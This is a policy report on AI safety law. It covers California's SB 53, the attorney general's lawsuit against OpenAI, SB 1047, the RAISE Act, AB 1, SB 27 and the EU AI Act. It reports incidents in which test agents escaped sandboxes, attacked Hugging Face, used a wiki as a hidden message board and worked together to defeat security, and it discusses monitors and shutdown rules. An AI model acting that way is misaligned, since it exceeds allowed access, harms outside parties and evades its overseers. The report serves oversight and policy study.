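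*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, introduces a bill to widen the reporting duty. The document says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the existing reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows therefore comes from companies' voluntary reports.

The legislature had knowingly chosen a narrow definition. According to the September 2025 analysis by the committee Bauer-Kahan chaired, amendments made to address opposition had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A narrow definition spares the state from sorting through trivial reports, but it leaves out near misses, which are nuclear inspectors' main source of lessons between accidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was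 strong but did not consider the work finished.

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the public might not have heard about it. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, due to start in 2027, will be anonymised. KQED contrasted this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches.

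### California's lawsuit

Other states also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued the company and the foundation linked to it on 16 November.

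The complaint's caption cites two general laws rather than the state's AI act. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's choices rather than "rogue" AI. If he proves that OpenAI broke its own policies, this would be one of the few clear cases of a frontier developer doing so.

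The second law concerns public nuisance, or interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that people who depend on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He is essentially making the externalities argument to a judge instead of a legislature.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

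He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Court orders about how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the money.

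OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri added that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. The objection about being singled out may help OpenAI against the charge that it was unusually careless. It is a much weaker argument against regulation, because a danger common to all the major labs is a reason for rules that apply to all of them.

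The court has not ruled on any of this. If the deception claim succeeds, safety promises would gain some legal force in California without a new statute. But companies might respond by promising less, since a company that has never described its monitoring is hard to accuse of misleading people about it. California's AI act limits their ability to do this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though it doesn't set the standards the framework must meet.

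### Does one failure discredit the frameworks?

The attack shows that one company's safeguards failed in one kind of test. A defender of self-regulation can reasonably call the failure a mistake in how OpenAI set up that test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, insists on separating what the models did from what the system around them permitted. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model at the time, use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

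Critics have some evidence from other companies that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing. So the incidents at OpenAI were probably not just bad luck. But nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran without trouble, or how many incidents they did not disclose. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean the others had none.

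A stronger reason to generalise is that OpenAI decided which protections to switch off, judged the sandbox good enough and interpreted the early signs, and no outsider was in a position to object. Most other companies' frameworks also leave such decisions to the company.

It is harder to show that a law would have prevented the attack. California's act had been in force for six months, and OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Neither the act nor the agreement prevented the attack, though the act prescribes no particular safeguards and the committee was OpenAI's own.

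A rule that companies must monitor every test of a dangerous model might have worked, if OpenAI's estimate about its monitors is right, but legislators would have needed more foresight to write it than to write a broader reporting duty. If that duty had covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, a 15-day deadline would have fallen around the middle of June, roughly a month before the attack. The staff would still have had to recognise that what they saw was reportable, and the state would have needed someone who understood why it mattered, when even the leaders of OpenAI's own response in July had not.

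### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case that OpenAI was open about what happened. It identified itself two days after its first alarm. The day before that, according to KQED, it had disclosed a separate incident in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In August it published a 37-page technical report, and it gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators took no payment, and Greenblatt calls the access an "excellent precedent". Lawsuits could discourage such openness if companies conclude that whatever they publish will end up in a complaint.

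The investigation was also limited. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack. The explanation of why the safeguards failed therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that a company that grants access can refuse it next time. One wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigations of serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators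 back twice when they needed more data.

The Hugging Face attack is also a weak test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim had already gone public. OpenAI's record is mixed on incidents that no victim had publicized. It announced the GitHub episode unprompted, but Gear Live (2026) reports that it did not confirm until around the start of September that agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI classed that as "an instance of misalignment" rather than a security breach, and said it was working on a framework for disclosing such events.

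If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about at most about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to the state. Many of the others may have been minor. Bonta's investigators obtained the total, but they say OpenAI has refused to give them the details they would need to judge whether they were.

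## How did American states move from published promises to mandatory oversight?

California's legislators first tried to make frontier developers legally responsible for the safety of their models in early 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a milder law that requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. By November 2026, Newsom's administration was arguing that the state should set the safety standards itself.

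### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and over $100 million of computing to train. A FLOP threshold appeals to legislators because a company can estimate the number of operations before training, when no one can yet test what the model can do.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could help cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year from 2026. The company would have had to report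 any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI's framework contains a similar rule, but OpenAI decides whether a model satisfies it. Under SB 1047, the developer would still have judged first, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. A violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

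OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

In the bill's findings, the legislature warned that AI without proper human control could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. After the veto, Wiener praised the large developers' commitments but pointed out that nobody could enforce them, and said that voluntary commitments by industry rarely work out well for the public.

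Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing, CalMatters reports, that it would curtail innovation. He also wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He further objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

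These objections conflict. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover more models, which would have made the bill more burdensome. Newsom had a point about computing power, because developers soon learned to get the same performance with less. But the law he signed a year later uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

Newsom's request for better evidence had more lasting effects. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical study of what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead the study.

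### The California Report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at Newsom's request, without endorsing or opposing any particular bill. They started from what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt useless rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. To address this, they recommended rules that generate evidence, such as requirements to publish safety information and report incidents. Such rules can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small, because they would help to show that it is.

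Bommasani and colleagues studied how governments had coped with similar uncertainty about older technologies. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that he intended only to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the underlying flaws remained, and they became much harder to fix once commercial networks and ordinary users had joined. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments have limited time to build safety into a technology.

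The tobacco industry's history shows what can happen when companies know more than the public. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers' own studies confirmed it, but the companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packs, while a bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. Much of the truth came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years.

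Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside assessment could have given governments evidence for better decisions.

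They also wanted to show that safety rules need not cripple an industry. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, despite opposition from carmakers. The rule did not make American cars unaffordable or less competitive.

The report draws the principle of "trust but verify" from these cases. Under this principle, the state should use companies' expertise because they understand their own models best, but someone independent should be able to confirm their claims. The report proposes tools including published safety information, whistleblower protection, third-party assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It extends the principle to models that a company uses only internally, noting that biosecurity rules apply to dangerous research whether or not anyone plans to release the results.

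The comparison with tobacco has its limits, and Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Cigarette makers hid a danger they had confirmed, whereas AI developers often don't know how dangerous their models are, so access to their internal files would resolve less. AI developers also publish a good deal of unfavorable information about themselves. The report relies heavily on these disclosures to argue that the risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

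However, a state that learns about danger this way depends on companies continuing to volunteer the information. The report cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects once in use.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety information. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it took effect in January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

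The act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Its thresholds, safeguards and conditions for release |
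| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Which tests to run and whether outsiders take part |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | How to assess the risk |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
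| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers, and large ones must also provide an anonymous channel | How to investigate the reports |

In its framework, a company must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also explain how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. But the act doesn't specify how low a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough. A company could probably comply by giving an undemanding answer on every topic, provided it did what it had written.

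The act is stricter about whether companies keep their promises than about what they promise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a company's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The attorney general can therefore enforce a company's own policy with fines. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

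A company may still change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the act took effect, and the act gave the state no power to make Anthropic keep it. Anthropic had published and explained the change, which is roughly all the act requires.

This makes SB 53 a form of co-regulation. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but objected that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This criticism is much milder than those Stelling and colleagues made of the frameworks' contents, and the law's requirements match it. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office describes them as "focused largely on the public reporting"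 of capabilities, intended uses, risks and incidents.

Defenders of the act see this as its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report Ziosi and twelve colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. The writers know the subject well but are not detached from it. The lead writer and Cuéllar also worked on the California Report, one contributor has since joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic.

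SB 53 lets the state receive documents and take companies to court, but it gives officials no regular way to inspect a model or a company's work. They would have to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports or an investigation to discover that a company was not following its published framework.

### What the legislature cut, and what New York did

Earlier versions of SB 53 required more verification. The July 2025 version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, and would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as the technology changed. It would also have protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers. The final act requires no audits and protects only employees whose work involves safety risks. It leaves the legislature to update the definitions, with yearly recommendations from the state's technology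 department. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry's lobbying weakened the law.

Legislators could reasonably have worried about requiring audits when there were few qualified auditors and no settled standards. Certification under Responsible Care had shown that an audit can achieve little if it checks only management systems. But the 2030 start date already left more than four years to prepare, and cutting the audits removed the part of the bill that best fitted the word "verify".

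New York also weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027. It drops the ban and most of the penalties, but it requires faster incident reporting than California's law does and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

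| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Bans unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Requires independent audits | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
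| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois has also adopted a framework that Ziosi describes as inspired by SB 53. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits.

Similar laws in several states make compliance cheaper, because a company can write one framework for all of them. Hochul presented New York's version as part of a common benchmark while the federal government lagged. But a state that copies another's law also copies its gaps. The July 2026 break-in exposed one gap, since it was unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report it.

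### Verifiers, auditors and a "kill switch"

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that add some of the checks SB 53 lacks. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which review AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reports that the two lawmakers had been promoting the bills together. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists other bills in the same, much larger package, on healthcare, advertising, chatbots and employers' use of automated decisions.

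An auditor on the AB 1405 registry assesses whether a system complies with state law. For SB 53, that could mean little more than confirming that a company followed its own undemanding framework. A verification organisation under SB 813 is supposed to examine the safety of the system itself, which is more useful but much harder. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 seems to require frontier developers to submit to review, since the governor's office was still presenting mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal two months later.

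Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that told state agencies to implement both laws faster. In *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), he also promised to advance an AI "kill switch". The order does not require one, but it asks experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

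In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cites "inaction by Congress" and describes his recent measures as a response to the year's events. He mentions apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. He also mentions AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security.

Incidents like these provided the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for in 2024, though through accidents rather than research. They also strengthen the case for SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but they don't prove that the whole bill was right. For example, its ban on unreasonably risky releases might not have covered an attack by agents that OpenAI was still testing.

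### "The state, not companies themselves"

The experts' advice led to a report from California's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three academics who study technology and governance: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

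Its main recommendation reverses the division of labour in SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

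California officials gave two main reasons for stricter checks. Models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents, and developers were pushing to have AI create new AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom warned that without stricter checks, people could lose the ability to see and control how the technology develops. He also attacked President Donald Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, and compared this to letting "the fox guard the henhouse".

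That comparison would also apply, to some extent, to SB 53, which lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Newsom did not present the new proposals as an admission that his law had failed, and the state had had less than eleven months to find out whether it had. The officials base their argument on incidents and forecasts, not on a finding that companies had broken the law.

Applying baseline standards to all AI companies would answer the objection in Newsom's veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. It could also burden companies that could not cause a catastrophe, unless the standards vary with the danger. The standards would also be hard to write. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability leaves much to judgment, and a state agency would face the same difficulty while knowing less about the model. A standard that requires particular tests and monitoring would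 be easier to write than one that requires a model to be safe.

Ziosi reached more cautious conclusions eight days earlier. That report also treats SB 53 as only a first step, and urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. But it puts more weight on building the capacity to verify companies' claims and using the results to guide later laws. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since a state that spends several years gathering evidence may act too late if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, while early standards could lock in mistakes if it isn't.

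### AB 1: evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, Californian lawmakers turned many of these recommendations into bills. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bills, describes AB 1 in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and generally tougher rules.

AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and change the definition of a large developer. SB 53 defines one by revenue, so a well-funded start-up that trains powerful models but sells little can escape its main duties. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1 would apply the strongest requirements to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would include such start-ups.

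Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that they would also have to address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement. AB 1 would extend incident reporting to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026, and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. A company would have one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk.

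The largest change is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer stationed inside a company with continuing access to its work. California would assign evaluators to large frontier developers. Unlike METR's reviewers, they would not depend on the company's goodwill to get in or come back. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly bases its own inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. But access is only useful if evaluators can judge what they see, and it is still uncertain whether they can do so for frontier models.

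The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about it, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. The office has experience of acting quickly because it already coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, but it would need people who understand frontier models. AB 1 includes provisions for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could help. The federal order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much discretion such a power can involve. Whether California's version would be fairer depends on what evidence the office would need, whether it had to publish its reasons and how fast a company could appeal.

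### SB 27: limits on the speed of research

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes much further than AB 1. It would let the state limit how fast a company develops its models, whereas SB 1047, SB 53 and AB 1 all deal with how safely the company develops them. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) compares SB 27's limits to speed limits.

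*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that would take effect from 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's computing that it may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would bar a company from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after it last changed the model's weights. During that period, the company could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. Each change would restart the period, so a company would have to leave a model's weights unchanged for the whole period before using the model to help develop its successor.

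Both would apply only to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Office of Emergency Services would set the limits and could adjust them. It could also require companies to devote a minimum share of computing to reducing risk. For enforcement, companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among research, risk reduction and customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

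Becker's argument is essentially the prisoner's dilemma. White quotes him in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as saying that "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the same press conference that basic safety practices exist but companies largely don't follow them, because nobody has the time and no company will risk falling behind. Adler now works for an organisation that promotes AI standards, so he has a professional interest in this view, but it fits what many current employees say. The delay in SB 27 resembles the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted on its own and the longer one Amodei wants governments to require. If the bill passed, a company that waited would know that its Californian rivals had to wait too.

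The cap's design is more questionable because it limits the share of a company's computing that can go to research, not the amount. Under a 50% cap, a company with 300 units of computing, most of which serve customers, could use 150 for research. A smaller rival with 120 units could use only 60, even if it were more careful. The larger company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve more customers. This rewards companies for having a large commercial business, which has little to do with safety. The minimum share for risk reduction has a similar problem, since many experiments make a model both safer and more capable, and companies would want to count them as safety work.

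Mowshowitz reports that a well-known OpenAI employee who writes as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about fractional caps in SB 27. Other employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bills, though this does not commit their employers. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but expects "some very good objections" to SB 27's main provisions. He says that a year earlier he would not have supported such a law, because the state might apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he believes recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A legislator who doubts that forecast has much less reason to accept the risk.

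Some critics will probably call the bills regulatory capture, because they expect any rule that applies to the leading developers to favour them. Mowshowitz replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since the main restrictions apply to them and not to smaller companies. That seems right for SB 27's limits on research. Capture could still happen later if the companies came to dominate the agency that sets the limits or the pool of qualified evaluators.

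A harder objection is that California has no practical way to cap research in China, and a strict cap might lead American companies to move some work elsewhere if the law allowed it. Still, California's laws affect more frontier AI development than almost any other state's could, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 mainly to gain time for safety research and a more durable slowdown. They have also advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. On those terms, a short delay might be worth having even though it would not end the AI race.

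Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Some in the industry also support legislation in general. Newsweek quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, as saying that governments will need to define "the safe frontier" in law in 2027 and that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", though he was not endorsing these bills. Two more bills, SB 11 and SB 13, were introduced the same day as the first two, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

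SB 27's timetable is very tight. The legislature does not begin its main work until 4 January 2027, and ordinary Californian statutes take effect the following January. To start in April, SB 27 would probably have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsom will have left office by then, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto it. Congress may also intervene, since a draft federal bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

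## Why did the European Union make rules binding when other governments held back?

European officials chose to regulate AI by law before any company had published a frontier safety framework. Companies and expert groups had been producing large numbers of voluntary ethics principles since the mid-2010s, but the officials found these inadequate, mainly because nobody could enforce them. California's legislators later made a similar complaint about the frameworks. But the Europeans were thinking more about biased hiring software and facial recognition than about catastrophes, and they wanted a single set of rules for a market of 27 countries.

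### From ethics guidelines to a promised law

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to write guidelines on AI ethics. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The experts also wrote a voluntary checklist that companies could use to assess themselves. More than 350 organisations tried it, and a revised version came out in July 2020.

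Some of the experts were unhappy with the guidelines. In *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, one member of the group called them a compromise "of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world on the subject. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports another member's claim that industry participants had played down the risks and that the head of a technology lobby group had got the term "red lines" removed. A section on long-term risks, including the danger of extremely intelligent systems, was also dropped. These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and the lobbyist declined to comment, but they help explain why campaigners wanted the process to continue. Access Now, a digital rights group with its own member on the panel, wrote in *Laying down the law on AI* that the guidelines could only be a first step.

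The European Commission did not wait to see whether the alternatives to binding rules worked. In 2019 its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI, and the Commission cited that promise when it proposed the AI Act two years later. When officials compared the alternatives in between, their president had already promised a law.

The European Commission gave its reasons in a White Paper of February 2020. The trial of the checklist had shown that in many industries no existing law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Even laws that did apply, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring, were hard to enforce against a system whose reasoning nobody could follow. A rejected applicant might never find the evidence needed to go to court. The Commission also thought that distrust was slowing the adoption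 of AI and that national governments would soon take different approaches. Denmark had launched a prototype "data ethics seal", Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and an official German commission wanted five levels of regulation, up to an outright ban.

The White Paper proposed mandatory rules only for high-risk uses. In general, both the industry and the use itself had to be risky. Healthcare might qualify, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would rarely justify a law. Recruitment software and remote facial recognition, however, would always count as high-risk.

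### Why the Commission rejected a voluntary label

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed act, compared five options with doing nothing. The Commission expected that if the EU did nothing, companies would keep announcing ethical principles to reassure customers. It argued that these could not build enough trust because "no external party or regulator is actually empowered to check" whether companies respected them. Consumers would also have to work out which company's promises applied to which product. After enough incidents, they might learn to prefer companies with good records, but people would be harmed in the meantime, and large companies with familiar brands would benefit most.

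One alternative was a voluntary European label for trustworthy AI, which ministries in 14 member states supported in some form. Companies that applied would have had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. They would have assessed themselves first, and national authorities would then have checked their compliance. A company that claimed the label falsely could have been fined.

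The table shows how the Commission rated each option against doing nothing.

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | No better | No better | No better | Partly better | Yes |
| Separate laws for particular uses | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better | Yes |
| Mandatory rules for high-risk AI | Better | Better | Better | Better | Yes |
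| Mandatory rules for high-risk AI, voluntary codes for the rest | Better | Better | Better | Much better | Yes |
| Mandatory rules for all AI | Much better | Better | Much better | Better | No |

The label's weakness was that companies could stay out. The Commission thought the label might become so common that every company would have to meet its standard, but called this "by no means certain". The makers of the riskiest systems might never apply. The Commission was so unsure how many companies would join that it estimated their total cost at anywhere between zero and about €3 billion.

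The Commission's complaint that companies would stay out of a voluntary label was a prediction, since nobody had tried such a label across Europe. It applies only partly to the later frontier frameworks, because most leading frontier developers adopted one and staying out was not the main problem. The label would also have been stricter than those frameworks, since a public authority would have checked each company's claims and punished false ones. The Commission's other complaint, that outsiders had no power to check ethical principles, fits the early frameworks much better.

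The Commission's evidence on trust included an example of the backlash that unregulated AI could provoke. In June 2020, after complaints of discrimination, IBM stopped selling facial recognition systems, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. A defender of self-regulation could reply that these three large companies changed course without a law.

Mandatory rules for all AI scored highest on safety and enforcement, but the Commission judged them disproportionate because they would burden many harmless systems. It chose mandatory rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for everything else. The appeal of this option depended partly on how many systems would be high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the estimate of about 10%, given how broadly the act defined "high-risk", and wanted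 a substitute assessment.

The Commission rejected voluntary rules, but its mandatory rules still relied heavily on companies to judge themselves. Most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance before selling them. The Commission wanted compulsory third-party checks only for remote biometric identification in public places and for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. National authorities could inspect the other systems after they went on sale.

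The single market mattered for legal as well as economic reasons. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures to improve the single market. It therefore had to show that different national rules would obstruct trade. It described its general objective as a properly functioning single market for trustworthy AI, with the protection of safety and fundamental rights as one of four specific aims. A government without such a market would have had less reason to act in 2021, even if it agreed with everything the Commission said about ethical principles.

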